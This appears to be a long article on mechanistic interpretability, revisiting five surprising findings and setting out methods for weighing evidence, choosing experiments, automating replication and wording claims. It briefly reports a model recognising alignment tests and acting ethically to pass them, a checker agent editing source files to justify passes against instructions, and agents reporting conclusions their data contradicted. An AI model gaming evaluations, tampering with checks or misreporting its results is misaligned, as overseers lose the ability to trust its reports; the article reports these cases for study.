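A wrong interpretation can persist through many agreeing results until someone changes the analysis. The five findings below surprised many researchers when they appeared, and later studies have re-examined each one using a different analysis, a different model or both.

### The board inside Othello-GPT

Othello is a game on an 8 × 8 board in which players take turns placing discs and flip any opposing discs they enclose. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small GPT model to predict the next legal move from the earlier moves. They never gave it the board or the rules. In the main training set, every move was chosen at random from the legal ones, so there was no strategy to learn.

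A probe with one hidden layer could read the contents of the squares from the model's activations with an error of 1.7%, compared with about 26% for a network with random weights. Linear probes had errors above 20%. The team then used the nonlinear probe to alter the activations as if one disc had changed colour, and the model switched to moves that were legal on the altered board. This worked even for boards that can't arise in a real game. These results would have surprised a sceptic who expected the model to learn only which moves tend to follow which.

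The evidence that the model tracks the board was already strong. The comparison with a random network showed that the probe's accuracy didn't come entirely from the probe itself, and memorised sequences would be little help on impossible boards. The claim that the model stores the board non-linearly had much weaker support, because it depended on the failure of linear probes with one set of labels. It was also more surprising, since many researchers expected networks to store a property as a direction in their activations.

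Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), went back to the same network with new labels. The model predicts moves for both players, so it could record whether a disc belongs to the player about to move rather than whether it is black. Let c be the disc's colour (+1 for black, −1 for white), t the player to move (+1 for black, −1 for white), and m the ownership (+1 if the disc belongs to the player to move, −1 otherwise). Then:

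c = m × t

If the activations store m (whether a disc is "mine" or "yours") along one direction, a linear probe for colour will find very little, because m matches the colour only about half the time over a whole game. A probe with a hidden layer can recover the colour by multiplying m by t (whose turn it is). When Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes to label each square "mine", "yours" or "empty", accuracy rose above 99% in the later layers. Pushing the activations along the probes' directions also changed the predicted moves as intended.

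This follow-up used the original weights, so it corrected the interpretation but did not test whether other networks learn the board. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models of different designs on the game, including T5, Llama 2 and Qwen2.5. They report up to 99% accuracy in matching the models' features to the board without supervision, and the features were very similar across models.

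The board representation has therefore held up, in a simpler form than Li and colleagues proposed. It is less clear how complete a "world model" it is. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, adapted Othello models to new tasks and found that the models often treated different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both.

### Heads that oppose the right answer or take over

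The IOI study found two kinds of attention head in GPT-2 small that most people would not expect. Negative Name Movers work against the correct answer, and Backup Name Movers take over when the main Name Movers are removed, so the model suffers less than expected. The measurements were solid for one model and one task, but the explanations were guesses. Wang and colleagues suggested that the negative heads hedge against confident mistakes and that dropout had produced the backups.

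*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studied one of the negative heads, 10.7, on ordinary text. It found that the head lowers a word's score when earlier layers already predict the word and the word has appeared in the text. After "All's fair in love and", for example, the earlier layers favour "love" because it has just occurred. The head attends to "love" and lowers its score, which makes "war" more likely. When the team restricted the head to this operation, it kept 76.9% of its effect.

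On the IOI task, the right answer is a copied name, so a head that usually corrects indiscriminate copying lowers the right answer's logit. The same mechanism explains part of the backup effect. Suppose the Name Movers raise the right name's logit by 4 and the negative heads respond by lowering it by 1.5. If the Name Movers are removed, the negative heads have nothing to suppress, so the logit falls by 2.5 rather than 4, even if no other head takes over. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the compensation in an IOI experiment to copy suppression.

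McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found compensation in a much larger model, with 7 billion parameters, and named their paper, *The Hydra Effect*, after it. When they removed an attention layer during factual recall, a later layer made up for part of the loss. The model was trained without dropout, so dropout isn't necessary for the effect, though it may still have contributed in GPT-2.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) extended the result to single heads in several model families and to ordinary text. The repair was incomplete and varied considerably between prompts. Some of it came from the final normalisation step, which divides a model's activations by their overall size. If removing a head reduces that size from 10 to 9, every remaining contribution grows by about 11%, even if no component acts as a backup.

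The original observations still hold and extend beyond the IOI task, but several partial explanations have replaced the dropout explanation. The findings also affect how researchers interpret other ablations. Méloux and colleagues describe the Hydra effect as overdetermination, in which several pathways are each enough to produce the behaviour. A small drop after an ablation therefore doesn't show that the component was inactive beforehand.

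### Where a fact is and where to edit it

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues used causal tracing to find where a language model recalls a fact:

1. Run the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", and save its activations.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the words "Space Needle", so that it no longer answers "Seattle".
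3. Restore one saved activation at a time and measure how much of the probability of "Seattle" returns.

Middle-layer MLPs had a particularly large effect at the last word of the subject. The team then built ROME, a method that edits the weights of one MLP in this region, and used it to make the model give a new location for the Space Needle. The successful edits seemed to confirm that tracing had found where the fact was stored.

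If so, an edit should work best in the layers where tracing has the largest effect for that fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this prediction in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, mainly on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. The correlation between a layer's tracing effect and the success of an edit there was close to zero. Edits often worked well in layers that tracing had not singled out. The layer's number alone predicted success much better than the tracing effect did, and adding the tracing effect hardly improved the prediction.

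The team also tried other editing methods and several versions of the editing problem. Tracing helped a little in only one version, where the edit had to make the model give the original answer despite the noise. That task closely resembles the tracing procedure.

This was strong evidence against using causal tracing to choose a layer to edit. It was weaker evidence against the claim that tracing finds where the model recalls a fact, because an edit might override a fact without touching the place where the model stores it. But it removed much of the support that successful edits had seemed to give that claim. Suppose an edit has a 95% chance of success if the layer stores the fact and a 90% chance if it doesn't. A successful edit then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.06, which raises a reader's confidence that the layer stores the fact from 50% to 51%.

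Wang and Veitch (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, with a different behaviour and different components. They searched for the best edit at each chosen location and found that editing randomly chosen attention heads could work as well as adjusting the whole model. But in *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024), Guo, Syed and colleagues benefited from localisation. They identified the components that look up a fact, rather than the ones that restore the output, and edited only the lookup components. The new answers held up better when the question was rephrased, and the models were slower to relearn the old ones. So the result of Hase and colleagues still holds for causal tracing, but it doesn't extend to every way of locating a fact.

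### A patch that works through a dormant pathway

Activation patching usually replaces the whole output of a component, but a researcher who thinks a property occupies a single direction can replace only the part of the activation along that direction. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that the model can then answer as though the property had changed even if it doesn't store the property there.

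Two dimensions are enough to see why. Suppose a component outputs two numbers, a and b. The first is −1 on the base prompt and +1 on the source prompt, but no later layer reads it. The second could influence the output, but it is 0 on both prompts. The signal the model really uses, s, travels through another part of the network, and is −1 on the base prompt and +1 on the source. The model's output is:

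y = s + 2b

Now patch the base run along the diagonal direction v = (1, 1)/√2. With h for the pair (a, b), the rule is:

new h = base h + [v · (source h − base h)] × v

The two activations differ by (2, 0). The part of this difference along v is (1, 1), so the patch changes the pair from (−1, 0) to (0, 1). The output becomes −1 + 2 = +1, the same as on the source prompt.

| What the researcher patches | (a, b) afterwards | Output |
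|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (−1, 0) | −1 |
| a alone | (1, 0) | −1 |
| b alone | (−1, 0) | −1 |
| Both a and b | (1, 0) | −1 |
| The diagonal direction | (0, 1) | +1 |

The diagonal patch takes information from a number that doesn't affect the model's output and writes it into a pathway that is normally inactive. Patching the whole component doesn't change the output, which shows that the component doesn't carry the signal. Researchers often find directions by training them to change the output as much as possible, which favours such a diagonal wherever one exists.

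Makelov and colleagues found a direction of this kind in an MLP layer of GPT-2 small on the IOI task. Its effect depended on a part of the direction that doesn't affect later layers. As a positive control, they also patched a direction where the known circuit carries the relevant information, and its effect did not depend on such a part. They found the same illusion in factual recall, and showed that patching along one direction there is closely related to a ROME edit. This could explain Hase and colleagues' result, since an edit can activate a dormant pathway and so succeed in a layer that doesn't store the fact.

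Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed the main method for training such directions, published a reply. They accept that the examples are useful but argue that the definition of an illusion is too broad, because some intuitive and desirable explanations also meet it. A test based on the definition could therefore reject explanations that Makelov and colleagues would accept. Wu and colleagues also attribute the illusions found in real models to how Makelov's team trained and evaluated its directions.

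Part of the difficulty is that a pathway can be partly active. If b in the example were instead −0.5 on the base prompt and +0.5 on the source, the diagonal patch would move b from −0.5 to +1, a change of 1.5. Two thirds of that change would come from the ignored number and one third from the real difference in b. Whether this counts as an illusion depends on the definition.

The mechanism isn't in doubt, since anyone can check the arithmetic, but how often it misleads researchers in practice is less certain. Sutter, Yao and colleagues used alignment maps to find parasite features that work in much the same way. These features appeared in other tasks, which suggests the problem isn't confined to the original experiments.

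### A global workspace in language models

In July 2026 Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. According to global workspace theory, information becomes conscious when the human brain makes it available to many specialised processes at once. The team claims that language models have a small set of representations with a similar function, which a model can report, control and reason with. It takes no position on whether models have subjective experience.

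The team found these representations with a new tool, the Jacobian lens or J-lens. At each word, a transformer keeps a running vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. The J-lens estimates how a small change to this vector at layer ℓ and position t would affect the final layer at the same or a later position t′. It averages this effect over positions and 1,000 prompts:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

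Multiplying an activation by J_ℓ and then by the model's output matrix gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are those that the activation would, on average, make the model more likely to produce now or later. Each token also has its own direction, and the J-space consists of the activations that a few of these directions (usually no more than 25) can produce together.

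In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to compute 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting. The lens showed "nine" in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones, although neither appeared in the output. In another experiment, the team asked the model to think of an item, such as a sport, and then name it. They swapped part of the activation for the corresponding part of another item's activation. The new item reached the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials when the team swapped the J-space part and in 5% when they swapped the rest, even though the J-space part held only 6% to 7% of the variance.

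The lens selects directions by their effect on future words, so some link to what the model reports follows from its construction, as the team acknowledges. The experiments on silent reasoning are more informative. When a passage is in Spanish, swapping the J-space direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French" makes the model name the wrong language and give the franc as the old currency, though it still continues the passage in Spanish. If the "French" direction only raised the probability of saying "French", the swap would not obviously change the currency answer.

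#### Replications in other models

Anthropic also published commentaries from outside experts in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). The experts disagreed about how surprising the result was. Four philosophers and researchers who study AI consciousness wrote that neither they nor the Anthropic team had expected it. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind had already suspected that models keep intermediate results in some shared space, so he needed less evidence to be convinced.

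Nanda and two colleagues had an advance draft and tried to replicate the findings on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B.

| Experiment | Result in Qwen |
|---|---|
| Changing the item the model reports | Weak effect in the expected direction |
| Holding a concept in mind on instruction | Moderate success |
| Separate bands of layers | Similar but less distinct |
| Concepts shared between languages | Replicated |
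| Facts that require an intermediate step | Some effect, but swapping the final answer worked better |
| Planning a rhyme, multi-step arithmetic | Failed |

Nanda considers the core claims replicated, but some of the evidence he found most persuasive in Claude did not appear in Qwen. To complete "the capital of the country that makes champagne is", a model might first compute "France". In Claude, swapping such an intermediate step worked better than swapping the answer in the relevant layers, which is hard to explain if "France" is merely similar to "Paris". In Qwen, it worked less well. Nanda suspects that his facts were too easy, and attributes the other failures to possible mistakes or a weaker model. These explanations are reasonable, but attributing failures to a weaker model treats the experiment as a test of generality in Nosek and Errington's sense, not a replication.

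Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) tested whether the J-space records who did what to whom, a question the Anthropic team had left open. Their paper, *A Bag of Concepts?*, used sentences such as "The doctor treated the nurse" and "the nurse treated the doctor", which contain the same concepts in different roles. In three open models, linear probes on the full residual stream identified the roles with 98% to 99% accuracy at the end of the sentence. Probes on the J-space part reached only 57% to 59%, slightly below those on a random subspace of the same rank. The full-stream probes' high accuracy at that position did not transfer to new pairs of people, so they had learned something specific to each pair.

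Removing the ten most active J-space directions harmed the grasp of roles in only one of the three models, Gemma 3 27B. Its accuracy fell from 99% to 74% when Dawlah and colleagues removed the directions at the person's name, while removing random directions had almost no effect. They also tried and failed to change the roles by pushing along fitted directions. But a separate check of their editing method failed in all three models, so this negative result may only mean that the edits were too weak. Their study is good evidence that the lens can miss information the model has, but it doesn't refute the claim that the J-space holds concepts for silent reasoning.

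#### What the lens selects, and what to call it

Some of the J-space's properties may come from the lens rather than the model. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and Liu, 2026) shows that the lens favours features whose effects stay consistent as they pass through the network. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) finds that it mainly picks up a few concepts that the model may soon put into words. Such a lens would tend to return a sparse set of influential, reportable concepts even if the model did not sharply separate them from everything else it represents. Neither analysis implies that the concepts are unimportant.

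Repeating the procedure with more data won't show whether a result comes from the lens or the model. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) fitted a similar lens to a model that handles images and text, using between one and 1,000 prompts. The broad difference between early and late layers was visible even with a single prompt, so the pattern is stable, but that alone doesn't show that it reflects a workspace. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026), which studies models that pass through the same layers several times, includes a more useful control. Removing ten directions chosen from random tokens left 87% to 97% of correct answers intact. Removing the ten best-fitting directions had a much larger effect, which therefore can't be explained by the loss of any ten directions.

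He and Wu (2026) explain in *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* that even a well-controlled ablation can't show that a workspace takes part in the reasoning. Suppose a model must say where the football is, and one module stores who holds it while another stores where each person is. The first could send the holder's name for the second to look up, or it could send the finished answer for the second to pass on. Cutting the connection breaks the model either way. He and Wu instead insert a message from another input, chosen so that the output shows whether the second module ignored the message, passed on its answer or combined it with local information. In a small language model built around a workspace, 97% of the outputs matched those expected if the module combined the two. Their main experiments used purpose-built models, so they provide a way to test the J-space but don't establish whether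 it takes part in reasoning.

The comparison with the human mind is the most disputed part. Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the theory, call the finding a landmark but note that the model largely lacks the recurrent activity that sustains a workspace in the brain. They also say that sudden, all-or-nothing entry into the J-space "remains to be fully demonstrated", although later analyses by the Anthropic team found some signs of it. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel, in The Intrinsic Perspective's *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall*, objects that the J-space can't serve as a falsifiable measure of consciousness. According to axrlab's *Anthropic's Global Workvibes Theory*, he also found no clear division into sensory, workspace and motor layers in open models.

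So far, there is good evidence that Claude keeps some intermediate results in a form the J-lens can read, and moderate evidence that other models do too. There is weaker evidence that these representations form a distinct system. How closely they resemble a global workspace depends partly on which features of global workspace theory a reader considers essential.

### Comparing the five

We chose these five cases, so they can't be used to estimate how often surprising findings hold up. They are also famous enough to have attracted follow-up work, which many other surprising findings have not received.

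| Finding | What has held up | What has changed or remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Othello-GPT | The model represents the board | The representation is linear and relative to the player to move |
| Negative and backup heads | Heads can oppose the right answer, and other parts can compensate | Dropout isn't necessary, and several mechanisms contribute |
| Tracing and editing | Causal tracing doesn't show which layer to edit | Other ways of locating facts may help |
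| Subspace patching | A patch can work through a dormant pathway | How to define an illusion and how common it is |
| Global workspace | In Claude, J-lens directions affect reports and some silent reasoning | How far it extends to other models, and whether "workspace" is the right name |

In the Othello and IOI cases, later researchers kept the observation and replaced the explanation. The results on editing and subspace patching had wider consequences because they exposed a weakness in evidence that many earlier papers had used. Suppose readers thought a subspace patch had a 90% chance of succeeding if a claim was true and a 10% chance if it was false. A successful patch would then raise the claim's probability from 20% to 69%. If dormant pathways make success 60% likely for a false claim, the same result raises it only to 27%. This correction applies to every paper that relied on the patch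 alone.

A careful reader could have spotted some of the weak points at the time. Wang and colleagues had not tested their dropout explanation, and the non-linear Othello claim depended on labels the researchers had chosen. Readers could have asked whether edits to other layers worked as well before treating a successful edit as evidence of where a fact is stored. The obvious check on a subspace patch was to compare it with a patch of the whole component. In the workspace paper, a reader could have given less weight to the link with verbal reports than to the experiments on silent reasoning, because the method partly guarantees that link.

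The answers to these questions were harder to foresee. The failure of the linear Othello probes did not suggest "mine" and "yours" as the right labels, and nobody could have inferred copy suppression from the IOI sentences alone. A reader in 2022 had good reason to believe both observations but leave their explanations open.

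## Combining the evidence, choosing the next experiment and wording the claim

Leaving an explanation open is easier when the evidence for it is laid out in one place. A researcher can do this in five steps:

1. Write down the claim and its rivals, including "something I haven't thought of".
2. Group the results so that any that could all come from one mistake are together.
3. For each group, estimate how probable the results are if the claim is true and if it is false, and give the ratio a range.
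4. Multiply the prior odds by the ratios.
5. Change the guesses one at a time and see whether the verdict survives.

In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) imagine a model that translates "the doctor" into Spanish as "el doctor", and a neuron that causes the masculine "el". If every doctor in the data is a man and every man is a doctor, the neuron could represent "doctor" or "male". In the first case the model infers gender from profession, which may be an unwanted bias, and in the second it doesn't. A researcher who has written down only the first interpretation may not think to test the model on sentences that distinguish the two.

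Because groups can still share flaws, the ratio for a later group should take the earlier ones as given:

ratio for A and B together = ratio for A × ratio for B given A

In the shared-error example, a second positive from the same method has a ratio of only 1.19, given the first.

### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented and serve only to illustrate the arithmetic.

A small language model writes computer code. In many programming languages, a string (quoted text) can open with a single or double quotation mark and must close with the same one. A researcher claims that the model gets information about which mark opened the string from attention head 6.2. Before she starts, she gives this claim a 20% chance of being true.

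She lists two specific rivals. The head might simply copy the latest quotation mark or apostrophe, whether or not it opened the string. Or it might do unrelated work, and removing it might upset the model in a general way. She then gets four kinds of result:

- She replaces the head's output with its average, and the model's preference for the right mark falls sharply. Ten reruns on fresh strings from the same templates agree.
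- She replaces the head's output with its value from a string that opened with the other mark, and the model's preference shifts towards that mark.
- She predicts that removing the head will do just as much harm when the string contains an apostrophe, as in "don't stop". If the head copied the latest mark, removing it would help here. The prediction succeeds.
- In strings of more than 100 tokens, removing the head makes no difference, although the model still chooses the right mark. She didn't expect this.

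In her table, each row takes the rows above it as given.

| Group of results | Probability if true | Probability if false | Ratio | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eleven runs with the average | 0.9 | 0.3 | 3 | 2 to 5 |
| Second ablation method | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.1 to 2 |
| Prediction on new prompts | 0.7 | 0.1 | 7 | 3 to 12 |
| No effect in long strings | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.33 | 0.2 to 0.7 |

The second ablation method adds little evidence because it counts only against the idea that removing the head disrupts the model in general. A head that copies the latest mark would pass both ablation tests. The results on the new prompts count against that alternative explanation, so their ratio is the highest. The anomaly has a ratio below 1 because the claim covers strings of any length.

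The four ratios multiply to 10.5. Odds of 1 to 4 become 10.5 to 4, so her confidence rises from 20% to 72%. If she had counted each of the eleven runs separately, the first group alone would have had a ratio of about 177,000.

She then changes one guess at a time and leaves the others alone.

| Guess she changes | Confidence in the claim |
|---|---|
| Prior, from 10% to 40% | 54% to 88% |
| Eleven runs with the average | 64% to 81% |
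| Second ablation method | 66% to 78% |
| Prediction on new prompts | 53% to 82% |
| No effect in long strings | 61% to 85% |

No single change takes her confidence below 50% or above 90%, so she can say that the claim is probably true, but not that she has established it. Her confidence would be 25% if every ratio were at the bottom of its range and 95% if every ratio were at the top. A reader who suspects she was too generous throughout therefore has reason to doubt that the claim is even probably true.

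She could also narrow the claim to strings of up to 100 tokens. The anomaly would then no longer count against the claim, and its probability based on the other three groups would be 89%. But she would have chosen the limit after seeing the result, so she should first test new strings on both sides of the limit.

### Are the ratios just opinions?

A sceptic can object that these ratios are subjective. Nobody measured the 0.3 in the first row, and a researcher who wants a higher final figure can adjust her guesses until she gets one. Writing the guesses as decimals may also make them look like measurements.

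The usual reply is that anyone convinced by the four results has made the same guesses without writing them down. When the guesses are written down, a colleague who thinks the new prompts deserve a ratio of 3 rather than 7 can substitute her figure and get 53%. The two then know what they disagree about and which experiment might settle it.

She can also measure some of the guesses. For the first row, she could run the same ablation on 100 heads known to do other work. If 45 of them passed, her 0.3 was probably too low, and using 0.45 would reduce the ratio from 3 to 2. The ratios are harder to adjust later if she chooses them before the results come in, much as Mahale registered his plan for the circuit study.

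This reply only partly solves the problem, because no control experiment can measure how probable the results would be under a rival explanation that nobody has thought of. The table of changes therefore deserves more attention than the final 72%, since it shows how much the conclusion depends on guesswork.

### Choosing the next experiment

An experiment is worth running if its result is likely to change what the researcher believes, and she can estimate this beforehand. Information theory measures uncertainty about a yes-or-no question in bits. With p for her confidence in the claim:

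uncertainty = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This is 1 bit at 50% and zero when she is certain either way. The expected information from an experiment is her uncertainty now, minus the average uncertainty she will have afterwards:

expected information = uncertainty now − Σ P(result) × uncertainty after that result

In the shared-error example, the reader was 35.5% confident after two positive results from one method, which leaves 0.94 bits of uncertainty. She can run the method a third time or switch to an equally good method with independent flaws.

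| | Third run of the old method | First run of a new method |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a negative result | 0.6% | 49% |
| Confidence after a positive | 35.7% | 69.6% |
| Confidence after a negative | 0% | 0% |
| Expected information | 0.004 bits | 0.49 bits |

The new method would give over a hundred times as much information on average, mainly because it has a good chance of proving the claim false. She can't make up the difference by rerunning the old method, since all further runs together would give only about 0.004 bits, no matter how many she did.

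The researcher with the quotation marks can compare her options in the same way. She is now 72% confident, and the probabilities are again invented.

| Next experiment | Success if true | Success if false | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twelfth run with the average | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.001 bits |
| Strings from other people's code | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.08 bits |
| Search for a backup head in long strings | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.15 bits |

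The last option is to follow up the anomaly. If the claim is true, another head may take over in long strings, and removing both should then break the model. Finding such a head would raise her confidence to 90%, and failing to find one would lower it to 50%. She could also account for time by dividing each figure by the hours the experiment takes.

### When to pursue an anomaly first

Before spending much time on an anomaly, a researcher should check that it is real. Rerunning the experiment on fresh data helps because the anomaly may rest on a single observation, and a bug in the code is often the most likely explanation.

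If it survives, she should put it first when it might reveal a flaw in the method behind her other results. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda et al., 2025) describes such a case with Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly dropped to 0% on Anthropic's existing alignment tests. The model had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action in order to pass them, so the excellent score could not be taken at face value.

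A team led by Jack Lindsey subtracted a direction associated with this awareness from the model's activations, and the rate rose to about 8%. That increase is evidence about the model only if subtracting unrelated directions doesn't raise the rate as much. Either way, the anomaly had to be investigated before the same tests were run again, because repeating them would have kept giving reassuring results.

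An anomaly also deserves priority when none of the listed hypotheses made it likely. The formula for expected information then understates the value of investigating it, because the formula counts only what an experiment would reveal about hypotheses already on the list. The IOI team found backup heads by following up such an anomaly.

A researcher can leave many anomalies for later. If an effect is tiny, or every rival hypothesis predicts it equally well, explaining it won't help her choose between the hypotheses. Nanda and colleagues value research driven by curiosity but warn that it can become an endless digression. One commenter on their post objects that important breakthroughs often come from open-ended curiosity, and that nobody could have justified them in advance by their likely use. A fixed time limit is a reasonable compromise. A researcher might spend a week on an unexplained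 result, then return to the experiment with the highest expected information unless she has found something.

### Checking the report itself

The calculation assumes that the experiments happened as described and gave the reported results. Checking this by hand is slow, so researchers have begun to automate it. Bai and colleagues built MechEvalAgent, a system based on the coding agent Claude Code, to study 30 pieces of interpretability research. It compares the plan, code and conclusions, reruns the experiments, and tests whether the findings extend to new data or models. The agent that reruns the experiments can't see the original report, so it can't copy the numbers. Another agent then compares the two sets of results.

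An AI agent's conclusions can contradict its own data. In one attempt to replicate the IOI circuit, the agent wrote that its results "strongly supported" the hypothesis. The original circuit retained 87% of the model's logit difference, but the agent's circuit retained −4.2%, so on average it gave the wrong name a slightly higher logit than the right one. In another study by an AI agent, of how models handle unanswerable questions, removing the supposed circuit did only 0.73 times as much damage as removing random components.

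Of the 30 projects, 80% failed at least one check of coherence, which covers mismatches of this kind and missing significance tests, and over 90% failed on reproducibility. A project counts as a failure if it fails a single item on a list. Bai and colleagues also ran every evaluation three times and passed an item only if all three runs passed it. If each run wrongly failed a sound item 5% of the time, independently of the others, 14% of sound items would fail. The figures show that defects are common, but they don't show that most of the conclusions are false.

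Three of the paper's authors judged how well the system worked, one per project. They agreed with it on more than 80% of the items. The system found 67 of the 87 problems they had found and another 51 they had missed. Agreement fell to about 45% for versions that couldn't run code. Judges who hadn't built the system would have provided stronger evidence, and with only one judge per project, we can't tell how often two judges would have disagreed.

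The checker's work also needs review. In early runs, it sometimes edited the source files to justify a pass, despite instructions not to, and the team had to restrict its access. It also missed problems that people caught. In one case, an agent reported a neuron's effect as an average over all tasks when the number came from the translation task alone.

*Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of the same name that proposes hypotheses about AI models and runs experiments on them. In one evaluation, the team gave the system the claim from each of 16 recent papers on nine topics, but not the paper or its code, so it had to design its own experiment. Testing a claim this way is closer to varied replication than to a rerun, because an error in the original code can't carry over.

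Three human experts and two language models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-sol, graded the work. The experts' average scores were:

| What the experts graded | Mechanist's score |
|---|---|
| Use of data | 87.2% |
| Experimental design | 83.3% |
| Execution | 92.2% |
| Analysis of results | 86.5% |

These scores rate how soundly the system ran its experiments, so 87% doesn't mean that 87% of the claims replicated. A careful experiment that contradicted the original paper could still score well if the system gave a plausible reason for the difference. Mechanist scored about 9 to 13 points higher than Claude Code, which sometimes made substitutions, such as using a different method of steering a model from the one the claim required. The experts rated Mechanist higher on all nine topics, while the language-model judges did so on only five and saw smaller gaps. The experts gave Mechanist only 67.4%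 on safety research.

Hiding the paper from an automated replication system doesn't guarantee independence, because the claim may have been in the training data of the system's language model, as Bai and colleagues warn. Mechanist can also revise its hypothesis or experiment and try again until its checks pass or its budget runs out. If a false claim had a 10% chance of passing each of five independent attempts, it would have a 41% chance of passing at least one. Anyone who uses an automated replication as evidence should therefore ask how many attempts it took.

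### Matching the words to the evidence

Even a sound result can mislead if the report describes it too strongly. The researcher with the quotation marks might choose among these sentences:

| Evidence | What she can write | What would need more |
|---|---|---|
| A probe reads the opening mark from the head's output | "The opening mark is decodable from head 6.2" | "The model uses head 6.2 to remember the mark" |
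| Removing the head does harm | "Removing head 6.2 weakens the model's preference for the right mark on these strings" | "The model needs head 6.2 to close a string" |
| Both ablations and the new prompts agree | "Head 6.2 carries information about the opening mark that affects the choice in shorter strings" | "Head 6.2 is the mechanism for closing strings" |

Joshi and colleagues tried to measure how often published claims are worded too strongly. They took 186 claims from 50 papers and placed each on Pearl's causal ladder twice, once for what the method can establish and once for what the wording implies. They classed "correlates with" as association, "mediates" as intervention, and "encodes" or "the circuit" as counterfactual. A claim has a gap if its wording implies a higher level than its method can establish.

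By this measure, 53.5% of the claims had a gap. Most were one level too high, typically when a paper described a patching result as "the circuit". About 12% were two levels too high, as when a paper took a probing result to show that "the model encodes" a property. The rate was the same in abstracts as elsewhere, so lack of space doesn't explain it. If phrases like "the circuit" are just conventional names, 12 of the gaps disappear and the rate falls to 47%.

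Claude Opus 4.5 extracted and classified the claims, while people defined the levels, reviewed the worked examples and arranged a check of 43 claims against the original papers. Seven language models, including Opus 4.5, then separately classified all 186 claims and found gaps in 34% to 66% of them, depending on the model. Opus 4.5 found gaps in only 42% when it worked from a fixed prompt. Agreement on the level of the wording fell below the threshold that Joshi and colleagues had set beforehand. The range of 47% to 54% therefore covers only one source of uncertainty, and the true range is wider.

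The result also depends on what "encodes" means. The paper's coding scheme puts the word at the highest level, but its checklist for authors treats "X encodes Y" as a claim of association. Under the checklist's reading, a probing paper that used the word would have no gap.

Joshi and colleagues counted how often a reader could take a sentence to mean more than the method supports, whatever its authors intended. A hedge such as "may encode" didn't lower the level they assigned to a claim. They stress that their figures don't show that the findings are unreliable. In one of their examples, a paper's claim to have fully reverse-engineered an algorithm goes beyond its method, although several groups have replicated its findings.

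Under their checklist, authors should name the quantity they measured, the level of evidence it provides and the level their claim requires. They should then list the alternatives they haven't ruled out, what they varied, and the models and tasks the claim covers. For head 6.2, the researcher could write: "In this model, removing head 6.2 weakens the preference for the correct closing mark in strings of up to 100 tokens, including those with apostrophes. We found no effect in longer strings and have not ruled out that other heads perform the same function." This is less striking than "we found the quotation-mark head", but a reader can tell what would prove it wrong.

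### Stating the assumptions

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, want authors to go further and state the assumptions behind their causal claims. A paper might report that patching a component changed the output and conclude that the component is part of the mechanism. That conclusion assumes, among other things, that the patch didn't work through a dormant pathway. Lin and Liu call these identification assumptions, a term from causal inference. Economists who claim a causal effect normally state theirs so that critics can challenge them.

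They propose five requirements. The abstract should state whether a claim is causal and, if so, name the strategy that supports it. The main text should have a numbered list of assumptions, with the evidence for each. For each core assumption, authors should report a test of it, show how the results would change if it failed, or state what finding would count against it. Authors should also discuss how the conclusions would change if the key assumptions failed.

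For the IOI circuit, the assumptions would include that the circuit contains all the pathways the model uses for the task, that patching doesn't activate parallel pathways, and that the logit difference captures the behaviour. The IOI team's discovery of backup heads is directly relevant to the first two.

A researcher who has followed the five steps for combining evidence has already done much of this work, because a false assumption can cause a shared error. Suppose patching head 6.2 from another string activates a pathway that is normally inactive. The second ablation method then provides no evidence, so its ratio falls to 1 and her confidence drops from 72% to 64%, a figure she can report in the paper.

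Lin and Liu support their proposal with two audits. In the first, one person coded ten hand-picked papers. None had a section on identification assumptions, though six discussed some of them. Eight used a measure such as faithfulness at least partly as a substitute for stating assumptions. In the second, two people coded 30 papers and again found no such section. But they saw only abstracts and basic details such as the title and venue, and would almost certainly have found none even if every paper had one, so the second audit is hardly any evidence about what the papers contain. The case for disclosure rests mainly on the logic of causal claims, and Lin and Liu say it doesn't depend on how common the problem is.

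They also answer three objections. The first is that interpretability is engineering rather than causal science. They reply that authors can avoid the requirement by not using causal language. The second is that formal rules are premature. They reply that they don't impose any particular framework and only ask authors to state what their interventions already assume. The third is that authors would paste in the same empty paragraph every time. Lin and Liu want reviewers to tell real assumptions and tests from boilerplate, but this depends on reviewers having the time.

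### Usefulness as the test

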